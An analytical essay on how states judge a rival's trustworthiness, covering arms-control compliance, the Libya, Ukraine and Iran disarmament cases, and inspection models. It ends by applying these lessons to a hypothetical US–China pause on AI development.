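Putin joined Trump and Xi for talks in Shenzhen in November 2026. According to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), they agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and repeated Reagan and Gorbachev's 1985 declaration that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought." The 2026 statement contained no limits and no steps towards any. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) adds that the statement set no timetable for the dialogue, and that Putin said it would not force countries to comply.

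A rival learns almost nothing from a statement like this, since an expansionist government loses nothing by signing it. Russia had endorsed the same formula in January 2022, shortly before its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The leaders' remarks about numbers were more revealing. Trump told Fox News that when he asked China to stop building, the Chinese asked whether he would give up 2,000 weapons, about half the American total. He said that would be hard for him. Xi's published remarks left out China's usual condition that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it will negotiate. The Arms Control Association noticed the omission, but the policy may not have changed.

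### The pledge on commercial hacking

The closest precedent for an agreement between the United States and China on software is a promise that Obama and Xi made in Washington in September 2015. Each said that his government would not carry out or knowingly support the online theft of trade secrets and other business information to give its companies a competitive advantage. The promise did not cover ordinary spying, such as when Chinese hackers had recently stolen the records of about 22 million people from the American government's personnel office.

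Neither side trusted the other much. The United States had indicted five Chinese military officers for commercial hacking in 2014 and was preparing sanctions in the weeks before Xi's visit. China denied stealing anything and pointed to Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance, including of the Chinese company Huawei. The two governments set up a hotline and regular talks between ministers, but no inspections, so outsiders have had to rely mostly on cybersecurity firms to judge compliance.

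Two of those firms seemed to disagree. CrowdStrike reported in October 2015 that hackers it linked to the Chinese government had tried to break into one of its customers the day after the pledge, and into several more technology and pharmaceutical companies over the next three weeks. FireEye reported in June 2016 that successful break-ins by 72 groups it believed were based in China had dropped from dozens a month in 2013 to a handful.

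Both reports may be accurate, because CrowdStrike was describing attempts in the first few weeks, while FireEye was counting successes over three years. More seriously, neither company could see why the hackers wanted the data. Stealing a drug company's files breaks the pledge if the files go to a Chinese competitor, but perhaps not if a military laboratory keeps them.

FireEye's figures also show that the decline began in the middle of 2014, more than a year before the pledge. The indictments may have contributed to it, as may Xi's reorganization of the armed forces and his campaign against corruption, which made it riskier for military hackers to sell their services privately. Or the hackers may have become better at hiding. If it was the threat of sanctions that changed Chinese behaviour, the pledge was mainly Xi's way of announcing a decision he had already made.

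American officials gave the pledge some credit at first. By late 2018 they were saying China was violating it, and prosecutors charged two Chinese men with hacking dozens of technology companies on behalf of China's Ministry of State Security. Beijing called the charges fabricated. Trump was then fighting a trade war with China, and his officials had cited technology theft to justify their tariffs, so they had reason to publicize violations. But several American allies blamed China for the same hacking.

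### Violation, withdrawal and expiry

A state can stop honouring an agreement by secretly violating it, by withdrawing as its terms allow, or by letting it expire. Only the first breaks a promise. Governments have not always punished violations or overlooked withdrawals and expiries, as they would if they judged each other purely on compliance.

| Agreement | How it ended, or how a party broke it | What the other side did next |
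|---|---|---|
| Interim Agreement on missiles (1972) | Expired in 1977 | Both kept to its limits and signed another treaty in 1979 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Secret Soviet violation | The United States stayed in |
| ABM Treaty | Soviet violation | The United States stayed in and delayed another treaty until the Soviets agreed to dismantle the radar |
| ABM Treaty | American withdrawal, 2002 | Russia signed a new arms treaty with Washington, then abandoned an old one |
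| START I | Expired in 2009 | Both signed New START four months later |
| INF Treaty | Alleged Russian violation, then American withdrawal, 2019 | Russia also stopped observing it |
| New START | Russian suspension, then expiry, 2026 | No new limits |

The expiry of an arms agreement seems to do little harm when both governments want a replacement, as they did in 1977 and 2009. In 2026 they did not, and Russian officials have treated the refusal of Putin's offer as evidence of hostile intent. The offer required very little of either side for a year, so the refusal was better evidence about intent than the treaty's expiry, which everyone had known about since 2021.

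Russia's response to the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty shows that a state can lose trust even when it acts lawfully. In May 2002, after Bush had given notice of the withdrawal but before it took effect, he and Putin signed a treaty cutting long-range warheads. The day after the withdrawal took effect, Russia said it was no longer bound by START II, which would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads. The legality of the withdrawal apparently mattered little to Russian planners, who were worried about what the United States would be able to do.

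These cases are too few to separate the effect of how an agreement ended from the effect of overall relations at the time. Almost any dispute between Washington and Moscow was becoming easier to settle in the late 1980s and harder to settle after 2014. The cases also exclude agreements in which one side disarmed first, such as the Budapest Memorandum, under which Ukraine gave up its nuclear weapons, and the Iran nuclear deal. Withdrawing from or violating that kind of agreement can do much more harm.

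A right to withdraw also limits how much a good record of compliance can reassure a rival. Six months' notice gave Russia some protection in 2001 because the United States could not build a nationwide missile defence in that time. Notice would give much less protection in an agreement to limit the training of AI systems if a state could keep its computers ready and gain a decisive lead soon after leaving. Its rival would have to believe that the state would want to stay in the agreement as well as comply with it.

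### Official verdicts on a rival

The U.S. State Department writes an annual assessment, required by law, of who is keeping their agreements. It must cover American conduct as well as that of other countries (U.S. Department of State, *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements*, 2023). The intelligence agencies supply the underlying facts, and the Director of National Intelligence must concur, while review groups inside the Pentagon oversee the Pentagon's own compliance (U.S. Department of State, 2024). Officials put as much as they can in the public version and keep the rest secret.

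In *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025), the U.S. Department of State judges the United States by the American reading of each treaty, with access to all the government's own explanations, and judges its rivals by what spies and satellites have picked up. The procedure has some safeguards, since an intelligence chief can object if diplomats claim more than the evidence supports, and the report distinguishes violations from mere concerns. But its contents page shows that only about four of its 51 pages cover the United States, and these reports regularly find that the United States has complied with its obligations.

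Outsiders can rarely check the State Department's compliance findings. When the first Trump administration was leaving several agreements, the Federation of American Scientists complained in *The State Department’s Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* that officials had blamed other countries while offering little evidence. The report's coverage can also change from year to year. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation noted that the section on biological weapons discussed only Russia in 2018 and added profiles of other countries in 2019. Part of the increase in countries under suspicion therefore reflected what officials had decided to write about.

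Russia's foreign ministry regularly rejects the American report and lists supposed American violations in response, and Kommersant gives the official view that the United States, rather than Russia, violated New START. In 2022 Russia complained to the Security Council that the United States was running a biological weapons programme in Ukraine. Only Russia and China voted for an investigation. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained.

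China mostly denies charges against it and accuses Washington of hypocrisy. In February 2026 DiNanno accused China of conducting secret underground nuclear explosions, which China denied. The Washington Times (2026) reported that he also said Trump was prepared to resume American nuclear testing because of what Russia and China had done. The charge may be true, but an administration that wanted to test would have had a reason to make it even if it were false.

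An accusation of cheating is stronger evidence when the accuser would have been unlikely to make it against an innocent rival. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an observer thinks a state is equally likely to be complying with a treaty or cheating. A government that wants to escape the treaty might accuse a cheating rival 90% of the time and an innocent one 60% of the time, so its accusation lowers the chance that the rival is complying only from 0.5 to 0.4. A government that wants to save the treaty might accuse a cheating rival 70% of the time and an innocent one 10% of the time, so its accusation lowers the chance to about 0.13. For the same reason, the charge that Russia had broken the INF Treaty was more persuasive coming from Obama, who had a large stake in arms control, than it would have been coming from an administration that disliked the treaty.

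The Reagan administration's record shows that hostile accusers are sometimes right, as it was about the Krasnoyarsk radar and Sverdlovsk. But it also accused the Soviet Union of supplying toxin weapons to its allies in Laos and Cambodia, where villagers had described a poisonous "yellow rain". Meselson and other scientists examined the yellow spots and found that they were largely pollen in the droppings of wild bees. Most scientists now reject the charge, although the American government has never formally withdrawn it.

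Evidence independent of the accuser settled each of these cases for outsiders, as far as anything did. That evidence was a map of anthrax victims, an admission by the accused, or pollen under a microscope. The same caution applies to findings of innocence, because a government may overlook small violations to protect a treaty it has just signed.

### Whether treaties change behaviour

The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2025) describes a long-standing dispute in Washington between people who think arms control does little to restrain adversaries and people who think it limits forces and guards against uncertainty. A high rate of compliance can't settle this dispute, even if the records are accurate, because states choose which treaties to join and probably prefer those that require what they already meant to do.

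Suppose that 40 of 100 states want nuclear weapons and 60 do not. A treaty bans the weapons but does not change any state's behavior. Of the 60 states that do not want them, 55 join, as do 10 of the other 40. Only 15% of members (10 of 65) then pursue nuclear weapons, compared with 86% of non-members (30 of 35). The treaty looks extremely successful even though it had no effect.

Political scientists' best-known debate about whether treaties constrain states concerns money rather than weapons. Members of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) can accept a legal duty not to restrict payments for ordinary foreign trade. Beth Simmons (2000) found that governments that had accepted the duty were less likely to impose restrictions, even after she controlled for economic conditions. Jana von Stein (2005) replied that the IMF encouraged governments to accept it only once they seemed ready to comply.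 When she modelled both the decision to accept the duty and later behaviour, most of the apparent effect disappeared. She concluded that the commitment mainly screened states and did little to constrain them. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins (2005) then compared countries that had accepted the duty with similar countries that had not, and still found an effect.

Both methods leave some doubt. Matching countries by their recorded characteristics works only if the records omit nothing important, and they usually omit a government's private intentions. Von Stein's model is designed to account for such hidden factors, but its results depend on assumptions about how those factors affect both joining and complying.

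Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu (2016) tried to account for how inclined each state was to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and still found that states that ratified it were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. This is some of the best statistical evidence that an arms treaty restrains its members. But most of those members are smaller states that international inspectors visit and great powers can threaten or protect, and nobody can pressure the United States or China in the same way.

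Whether von Stein is right may not matter much to a state trying to judge a rival. A treaty that only screened its members would not make an expansionist state behave better, but joining it could still be a signal that such a state would be reluctant to send. Joining the INF Treaty sent that kind of signal because it let foreign inspectors into missile bases. The Biological Weapons Convention was different, even for the Soviet Union, which joined as one of the three governments that officially kept the treaty's documents.

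The selection problem is worse in agreements between two rivals, because they write the terms themselves and can choose ones they would keep anyway. Nixon gave up biological weapons before he asked anyone else to, and Chinese hacking was declining before Xi promised to stop it. A future agreement on AI might likewise ban only what neither country wants to build, such as systems that launch nuclear weapons without human approval. Ten years of compliance would then be weak evidence that either country would honour a limit on the systems it most wanted. Compliance with a term that became a burden after the signing would be better evidence. The ban on intermediate-range missiles became a burden once China had built many of them. Russia apparently broke that ban, and the United States left the treaty.

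## States attacked after giving up weapons or while negotiating

While their arms treaties were in force, Washington and Moscow each kept enough missiles to destroy the other. Libya, Ukraine and Iran made agreements about nuclear technology without that protection, and stronger states later attacked all three. Officials in several countries have cited these cases as proof that a government should not disarm in return for a promise. But saying so carries little risk, and a government that already wanted the bomb would say it anyway. Ending inspections or building weapons risks sanctions or war, so those actions are better evidence of what a government has learned.

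### Libya

In December 2003, after nine months of secret talks with the United States and Britain, Muammar Gaddafi's government in Libya announced that it would give up its chemical and nuclear weapons programmes. The next month American aircraft flew about 25 tonnes of equipment and documents to Tennessee. Libya was far from having a bomb. It had bought centrifuges and a weapon design from the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, but much of the equipment was still in crates.

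George W. Bush said countries that gave up such weapons could expect better relations with the United States. Washington lifted most sanctions on Libya in 2004 and restored full diplomatic relations in 2006. Neither Washington nor London publicly promised to leave Gaddafi in power. The closest thing to a security guarantee was a 2006 joint letter in which Britain pledged to seek Security Council action if anyone attacked Libya with chemical or biological weapons.

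In February 2011 Libyans rose against Gaddafi, and his army advanced on the rebel city of Benghazi. The Security Council authorized force to protect civilians, with Russia and China abstaining, and American, French and British forces began bombing on 19 March. The air campaign went on until rebels killed Gaddafi in October. Robert Wright writes in *Nonzero* that a humanitarian intervention had turned into regime change, arguably exceeding what the Council had authorized.

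Within days of the first strikes on Libya, North Korea's foreign ministry said that the United States had disarmed the country with "sweet words" such as "guarantee of security", according to *Koreans say Libya proves need for strong defense* in Workers World, an American communist newspaper. A news report quoted by National Review (2011) mentions only promises of aid and better relations, which fits the public record better. The ministry's spokesman also called North Korea's policy of putting the military first a "very valuable deterrent", Deccan Herald reported. In February 2013, a week after North Korea's largest nuclear test up to then, its state news agency cited the "tragic consequences" for countries that had abandoned their nuclear programmes halfway, according to TRANSCEND's *North Korea Cites ‘Tragedy’ of Countries That Give Up Nuclear Programs*.

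North Korea had already tested bombs in 2006 and 2009, so Libya's fate can't explain why it built them. In February 2012, four months after Gaddafi's death, North Korea still agreed to suspend nuclear tests and enrichment at its main site in return for American food aid, though the deal collapsed when it launched a rocket that April. According to an analysis from the Council on Foreign Relations, North Korea learned from Libya to keep its weapons at all costs. The 2012 deal is consistent with that, because it would have let North Korea keep the bombs it had. Trump reinforced the lesson in May 2018, when he was preparing to meet Kim Jong Un and said that North Korea would probably suffer what Libya had suffered if there was no deal.

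Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, also drew the lesson publicly in March 2011, when he mocked Gaddafi for packing up his nuclear equipment and shipping it to the West. Yet four years later Khamenei let his government agree to ship most of its enriched uranium abroad, so the speech was a poor guide to Iran's later policy.

Vladimir Putin wrote in February 2012 that armed interventions encouraged countries to want an atomic bomb in their pocket. Russia already had thousands of nuclear weapons, but it did change how it voted at the United Nations. It had let the Libya resolution pass, but it vetoed resolutions on Syria in October 2011 and February 2012, and its diplomats cited Libya as a reason. Russia cast these vetoes even though they angered Arab governments it had been courting, which is some evidence that it no longer trusted Western governments to stay within a limited mandate. But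 Syria was an old Russian ally, and Russia might have protected it anyway.

The usual reply is that the West intervened because of a civil war and would have had the same reason to intervene if Libya had never disarmed. This is a good answer to North Korea's claim that the bargain was a trick. The United States and Britain spent seven years improving relations with Gaddafi, which suggests they were not preparing an invasion. His programme was also so primitive that he might not have had a working bomb by 2011 even if he had kept it.

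But the reply does not help a government that wonders how long its own bargain would last. Gaddafi's partners mostly kept their promises, and then a crisis unrelated to the bargain gave them a new reason to attack. If the chance of such a crisis is 5% each year, the chance of at least one within ten years is about 40%. A state that disarms needs the stronger side to hold back during those crises, and a promise to lift sanctions does not cover them.

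### Ukraine

When the Soviet Union collapsed, about 1,900 of its long-range nuclear warheads were in Ukraine. In the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, Russia, the United States and Britain assured Ukraine, as it joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), that they would respect its independence and existing borders, not use force against it except in self-defence, and not coerce it economically. They also promised to seek Security Council help if anyone attacked or threatened Ukraine with nuclear weapons, and to consult if questions arose about these commitments. By 1996 the last warheads had gone to Russia.

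None of them promised to fight for Ukraine. American negotiators insisted on the word "assurances" in the English text because they used "guarantees" for commitments to defend allies. Russia could also veto any help from the Security Council.

In February and March 2014 Russian troops seized Crimea, and Russia then backed an armed revolt in eastern Ukraine and sent its own soldiers to support it. Putin said that if the change of government in Kyiv was a revolution, Ukraine was a new state with which Russia had signed nothing. In 2016 his foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said that in the Budapest Memorandum Russia had promised only not to use nuclear weapons against Ukraine. The memorandum's text contradicts Lavrov, and Putin's argument would let any state escape its promises whenever the other side changed its government. Russia launched its full-scale invasion in February 2022.

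The United States and Britain kept their own promises, and the weapons they sent after 2022 went well beyond what the Budapest Memorandum required. Bill Clinton, who signed it for the United States, said in 2023 that he felt a personal stake in the war because he had persuaded Ukraine to give up its nuclear weapons. He also said Ukrainians did not believe Russia would have invaded if Ukraine had kept those weapons.

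Days before the invasion, Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, said that if the memorandum's signatories would not consult, his country could call the whole 1994 bargain into question. But Ukraine has stayed in the NPT and has no known nuclear weapons programme. It has spent heavily on conventional forces and sought to join NATO. Ukraine's restraint doesn't show that Ukrainians think they were right to disarm, because they might lose the Western aid they depend on if they tried to build a bomb. Finland and Sweden gave up decades of military non-alignment to join NATO, but they were reacting to the invasion itself and would probably have joined even if the memorandum had never existed.

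Many specialists reply that Ukraine never had a working deterrent to give up. Ukrainian troops guarded the warheads, but Moscow held the codes, and the long-range missiles were designed to hit the United States rather than a neighbour. Ukraine could perhaps have overcome these obstacles, since its factories had built some of the Soviet Union's best missiles and it also had bombers and cruise missiles. But it would have needed time, and a great deal of money that it didn't have, while Russia and the United States both pressed it to stop. Russia would also have had a reason to attack before Ukraine finished. The political scientist John Mearsheimer argued in 1993 that Ukraine should keep the weapons anyway, because nothing else would reliably deter a Russian attempt to reconquer it.

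The reply is therefore a strong reason to doubt that Ukraine would have been safe if it had kept the weapons. It does not excuse Russia for breaking its promise to respect Ukraine's borders. Of the three cases, this one provides the clearest evidence about trust in compliance, because the attacking state had signed a specific promise not to attack.

Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up Soviet warheads in return for the same assurances as Ukraine, and Russia has attacked neither. Both stayed much closer to Moscow than Ukraine did after 2014. Disarmament left all three exposed, but Russia attacked only Ukraine, which was moving out of Russia's sphere of influence.

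### Iran

In 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France and Germany to limit its uranium enrichment, a process that can make fuel for reactors or, if taken further, material for bombs. Iran could enrich uranium to no more than 3.67%, compared with the roughly 90% needed for a bomb, and keep no more than 300 kilograms of it. Iran shipped about 11 tonnes abroad and filled the core of an unfinished reactor with concrete, and the other countries lifted sanctions. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, repeatedly found that Iran was keeping to the main limits, though it twice slightly exceeded the limit on heavy water, which some reactors use.

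Trump pulled the United States out of the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018, while inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying. He objected mainly to the deal's terms, such as the lack of any limit on missiles. When Joe Biden's administration tried to revive the deal, Iran asked for a guarantee that no later president would leave it, and American negotiators replied that they couldn't bind Biden's successors. This is an example of the commitment problem, because even if Biden was sincere, he couldn't give Iran the guarantee it needed.

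Iran's treatment of inspectors changed along with its treatment by other states.

| Event | What Iran did next |
|---|---|
| The United States leaves the deal, May 2018 | Stays within the limits for about a year, then begins to exceed them |
| Assassins kill a leading nuclear scientist, November 2020 | Passes a law to cut back inspections, which takes effect in February 2021 |
| Explosion at the Natanz enrichment plant, April 2021 | Begins enriching to 60% |
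| Israel and the United States bomb nuclear sites, June 2025 | Suspends cooperation with the IAEA |
| The United States and Israel attack again, February 2026 | Lets inspectors into the Bushehr power station but not the bombed sites |

Iran had other motives for some of these steps. In 2021 it was trying to get sanctions lifted, and enriching to 60% gave it something to bargain with. But its repeated withdrawal of cooperation after attacks is much stronger evidence of lost trust than any speech, because withdrawing made foreign governments more suspicious and sanctions harder to remove.

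Israel and the United States attacked Iran in June 2025, while Iran was negotiating with the United States. Envoys had been meeting since April and had planned another round for 15 June. On 12 June Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors arranged to see it the next day, according to CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Israel began bombing on 13 June, and the inspectors never went. The United States joined in on 22 June, three days after Trump had said he would decide within two weeks whether to attack. Trump had earlier given Iran sixty days to make a deal, and that deadline had just passed when Israel attacked, so Iran had some warning that talking would not protect it. Israel was also not a party to the talks or to the 2015 deal.

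Trust recovered a little in September 2025, when the IAEA's director, Rafael Grossi, and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on how inspections could resume. IMNA's *IAEA Confirms Resumption of Nuclear Inspections in Iran* reported that by November inspectors had visited nearly all the undamaged facilities in Tehran. But the UN had reimposed its sanctions in the meantime, and on 20 November the IAEA's board demanded a full account of Iran's uranium. Iran ended the Cairo agreement the same day.

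Grossi attended the next round of diplomacy, indirect American-Iranian talks in Geneva on 17 and 26 February 2026, to advise on verification, as he recounts in the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). The agency reported on 27 February that success in the talks would help inspections, according to Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections*. The next day the United States and Israel attacked Iran and killed Khamenei.

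Both sides have since broken off attempts to end the war. Trump and Iran's president signed a memorandum in June, but it collapsed within weeks when Iran attacked commercial ships in the Strait of Hormuz, and the United States resumed its blockade of Iranian ports. The Russian magazine Expert reported that Trump said on 1 December he no longer wanted any deal. According to The Times of Israel's *‘Break the blockade’*, Iran has ruled out inspections of the damaged sites until the war ends.

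Before June 2025, inspectors visited Iranian facilities almost daily, according to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat. They can no longer say where Iran's enriched uranium is. The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60% just before the first attacks. That would be enough for ten weapons if Iran enriched it further, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. The bombing may have destroyed much of Iran's ability to enrich uranium, but it also ended the best way to know what Iran was doing.

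Iran says it would accept verification as part of a wider settlement. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) quotes Iran's ambassador to the IAEA as saying that giving inspectors safe access to the bombed sites was "materially impossible". Safety can't be the whole explanation, because Iran could tell the agency by letter what has become of the uranium, and it has not. It may be hiding the stockpile from another attack, keeping it to bargain with, or preparing to build a bomb, and outsiders can't tell which from its silence.

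Iranian politicians have called for leaving the NPT, but Iran remains a member. During the war, members of parliament introduced a bill to withdraw, and a committee spokesman called membership "meaningless" because the treaty had not protected Iran from attack (Tehran Times' *Iranian lawmakers push bill to exit NPT*). The same spokesman said that Iran's policy of not seeking nuclear weapons was unchanged. Lawmakers submitted an exit bill to parliament's presiding board in September, and in November a senior member still called withdrawal a "serious national demand", according to Press TV's *NPT withdrawal a 'serious national demand' in Iran* (2026). Iran has perhaps stayed in the treaty because leaving would look like an announcement that it was building a bomb.

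Defenders of the attacks reply that Iran was breaking its obligations. They have a real case, since by 2025 Iran was not a country that had disarmed and kept its word. The day before Israel struck, the IAEA's board found that Iran had failed since 2019 to cooperate over nuclear material at undeclared sites. The IAEA and Western governments believe that Iran had an organized weapons programme until 2003. Iran is also the only state without nuclear weapons to have enriched uranium to 60%.

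This makes the strikes weaker evidence that the United States attacks states that comply. But it can't justify the 2018 withdrawal, because Iran was within the limits then, and most of the enrichment that alarmed people in 2025 came afterward. In March 2025, American intelligence agencies told Congress that they did not believe Iran was building a weapon. A finding of non-compliance allows the IAEA's board to report a state to the Security Council, but it does not authorize anyone to bomb that state. The board did not report Iran until September 2026, fifteen months after the bombing began, and Russia and China voted against doing so.

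The accusation also does not explain why the attacks came during talks. A government that accepts negotiations usually hopes its rival will wait for the result. Iran's rival has now attacked during two sets of talks, and any government in a similar position would have reason to move its most valuable equipment before negotiating.

### Would disarming have been the mistake?

The cases of Libya, Ukraine and Iran are famous because they ended in war. South Africa dismantled six finished nuclear weapons around 1990, and Brazil and Argentina gave up programmes that might have led to such weapons. Nobody attacked any of the three afterwards. Trying to build a bomb can also provoke an attack, as when Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007. A fair test would compare states that gave up their programmes with similar states that kept theirs, but there are too few of either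 to say much.

North Korea is the strongest case for keeping nuclear weapons. The United States considered attacking it in 1994, before it had tested a bomb, and threatened it in 2017, but did not attack either time. But even in this case, the bomb may not be the reason, because North Korea's conventional artillery could have devastated Seoul on both occasions.

### What carries over to a pause on AI

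Wright thinks the side losing an AI race might take extreme measures to avoid subjugation, but he does not link the attacks on Libya and Iran to disarmament. Applying these cases to an agreement on AI is an inference, and its main weakness is that the United States and China both have nuclear weapons. If China stopped training more capable AI systems, it would still have its missiles. It would be in Libya's position only if the United States kept training them alone and built a system that could defeat those missiles, which James Fearon doubts is possible.

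Another difference is that Libya's partners gave up no weapons of their own. The United States and China would presumably pause together, so neither would start the pause at the other's mercy. The danger would come at the end of the pause, if one side could resume faster than the other. Suppose one side had dismantled its largest data centres and needed two years to rebuild them, while the other had only switched its machines off and could resume in two months. If the agreement collapsed, the second side would have a 22-month lead. Iran had this problem after 2018, because it had shipped its uranium abroad and filled a reactor core with concrete, while the United States could restore its sanctions within six months.

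If both sides instead kept their data centres, neither would be as exposed as Libya was after giving up its weapons programme, but each could be attacked for the reason Iran was. Iran's enemies feared what it could do with the material and skills it had kept, and they attacked although American intelligence did not think it was building a bomb. Under a pause, the United States and China would each have the computers and engineers to restart quickly, and would know that the other did too. In a crisis, either might attack if it thought the other was about to restart. Nuclear weapons would make both more cautious, but sabotage by cyberattack would be less dangerous than bombing and therefore more tempting.

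The crisis need not be about AI, just as Libya's was not about nuclear weapons. A confrontation over Taiwan could give either government a reason to abandon a pause both had observed for years. Negotiators could write rules for that situation, such as a promise to leave inspectors in place, but an AI agreement would not settle who governs Taiwan.

American dealings with Iran also show that presidents can't bind their successors. Obama's promise lasted less than three years, and Biden couldn't offer a more durable one. Beijing would have to expect the same of an AI agreement made by a president alone. A treaty approved by the Senate would be politically harder for a president to abandon, though George W. Bush withdrew from one, the ABM Treaty. China's leaders are no better able to bind their successors.

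The cases apply most directly to countries without nuclear weapons. If Washington and Beijing agreed to control advanced AI between them and asked Brazil and South Korea to give up any programmes of their own, a country that agreed would be relying on promises from much stronger states, as Ukraine did. It might ask to keep enough computing power to start again if the promises failed. The two great powers could object that this ability to restart was what made Iran dangerous.

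## Inspection and monitoring where trust is low

If the United States and China agreed to pause AI development, each would soon wonder whether the other was secretly continuing. Inspection could help them find out without either having to judge the nature of the other's government. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) broadly defines verification as one party's ability to attest to another's actions. But inspectors can check only what they can observe, and they must produce evidence before the rival finishes building its AI system.

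### How likely detection has to be

Suppose a state that cheats gains G if its rival doesn't find out in time, and loses L if the rival does. If d is the chance of timely detection, cheating is worth (1 − d)G − dL on average, compared with keeping the agreement. Cheating therefore pays unless

d > G / (G + L)

With G = 10 and L = 5, the chance of detection has to exceed 0.67 to deter cheating. Suppose monitors have a 0.2 chance of catching a violation in any one quarter. A secret project that takes five quarters then has a 1 − 0.8^5, or 0.67, chance of being detected, which just reaches the threshold. A project that takes two quarters has only a 0.36 chance of being detected, so cheating is worth 4.6 on average.

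Faster AI progress shortens the project by giving a state better methods. It probably also raises G, because a lead that grows quickly is worth more. With L still at 5, monitors would need the following chances of catching a violation each quarter.

| Length of the secret project | Total chance of detection at 0.2 a quarter | Quarterly chance needed if G = 10 | Quarterly chance needed if G = 40 |
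|---|---|---|---|
| Five quarters | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| Three quarters | 0.49 | 0.31 | 0.52 |
| Two quarters | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.67 |
| One quarter | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.89 |

Monitoring that is barely good enough to deter a project lasting five quarters would have to be twice as good to deter one lasting two quarters, and more than three times as good if the prize were also four times as large.

A heavier penalty would help. If L were 20 and G were 10, the threshold would fall to 0.33, and the two-quarter project would no longer be worthwhile. But the other side has to be willing to impose the penalty, and the mild American response to the Soviet germ weapons programme shows that a state can commit a serious violation and face little punishment. The penalty also has to come in time. The AI researcher Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that discovering a forbidden training run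 after the model has been trained and copied is informative but too late to serve as a warning.

Even with monitoring, states still have to make some judgement of a rival's character, because G depends on what the rival wants. An expansionist state has more to gain from a secret lead than a security-seeking one. If Washington thinks Beijing values such a lead at 40 rather than 10, it will insist on a 0.89 chance of detection instead of 0.67, and will therefore demand more intrusive inspections.

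Monitors also raise false alarms. If they wrongly report a violation in 5% of quarters, a state that complies for five years has a 64% chance of facing at least one false accusation. How a government reacts to an alarm depends on how much it already trusted its rival. Suppose an alarm is four times as likely when the rival is cheating. A government that was 90% sure of its rival's compliance would still be 69% sure after one alarm, but a government that was 50% sure would drop to 20%. Some trust is therefore useful even under inspection, because it lets an agreement survive a false alarm.

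### When inspectors see too much

A state could make detection nearly certain by letting inspectors go anywhere at any time. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why states so seldom do this. In their model, one state may arm in secret, and the other can offer it concessions in return for restraint. If the monitoring is good enough, neither needs to trust the other, and it doesn't matter whether either is expansionist. Leaving aside the discounting of future gains, the state that could arm will keep the deal if

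chance that cheating comes to light × value of the deal ≥ chance that arming succeeds × gain from success − cost of arming

The other side discovers cheating either when monitors detect it or when the cheating state succeeds and its new weapon becomes obvious. The value of the deal is what the two sides save by not arming or fighting.

In the model, some level of monitoring will always support a deal if inspectors learn only whether the state is arming, no matter how quickly the state could arm or how slowly its rival could respond. With perfect monitoring, a state that cheats under a deal is in the same position as one that arms without a deal, because its rival notices at once and takes just as long to respond. The deal therefore weakens neither side, and it saves both money.

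That result would be good news for an AI agreement, but it depends on assumptions that fit AI poorly. In the model, arming is purely a cost, whereas companies make money from advanced AI, so countries that limit it give up something valuable. The deal in the model also leaves the rival's ability to respond unchanged, but a country that had dismantled its data centres for a pause would respond more slowly than if it had never joined.

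In Coe and Vaynman's theory, the main obstacle to a deal is that inspectors learn more than whether a state is complying. Someone who checks a military base for banned weapons also learns where its defences are weak. A deal therefore has to give inspectors enough access to detect cheating, but not so much that the monitoring state would rather use what it has learned to attack. Suppose deterring cheating requires a 0.42 chance of detection each quarter, but the most access a state dares to give provides only a 0.3 chance. No deal on those terms can satisfy both sides, even if both would like one. This is another commitment problem, because the monitoring state can't convincingly promise not to use what its inspectors see.

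Iraq had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed the most intrusive inspections, because Saddam Hussein's government thought the United States would use them to help overthrow it. Washington had little reason to accept an innocent explanation for the obstruction, since Iraq had hidden much of its nuclear programme before the Gulf War and most of its biological programme for years afterwards. In 1997, 1999 and 2002, American intelligence agencies concluded, almost entirely by presumption, that Iraq was still pursuing these weapons. The United States invaded in 2003.

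Between the world wars, Britain resisted the inspections that a general arms limit would have required, for fear of exposing its own military weaknesses. France insisted on them because it could not otherwise be sure that Germany was still weaker. The great powers did limit the building of large warships, which their spies could count without anyone's permission. Most Cold War agreements likewise covered weapons that each side could monitor without the other's help. The superpowers accepted inspections, as under the INF Treaty, only when they thought the risk to their other secrets was fairly small.

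Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in their cases account for almost 40% of all military spending in the past two centuries. These rivals had other reasons to arm, so the fear of inspection may not have caused all of that spending. But the fear appears in the records of very different countries and periods, which makes it hard to dismiss as an excuse.

Inspection is also more dangerous for some states than for others. Coe and Vaynman compare a country where a free press reports on the government and private firms own the inspected sites with one where the government controls the press and the army runs the sites. Inspectors learn little in the first country that was not already public, but in the second they may learn about corruption, economic trouble or dissent in the army. China is closer to the second, so an agreement that gave American and Chinese inspectors identical rights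 would probably be more dangerous for China.

### Technologies that armies share with everyone else

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, explain why inspecting some technologies reveals more than inspecting others. When a technology's military and civilian uses look alike, inspectors need closer access to tell them apart. That access exposes many unrelated secrets if armies and industries use the technology widely. Vaynman and Volpe call the combination of these two conditions a "dead zone" for arms control.

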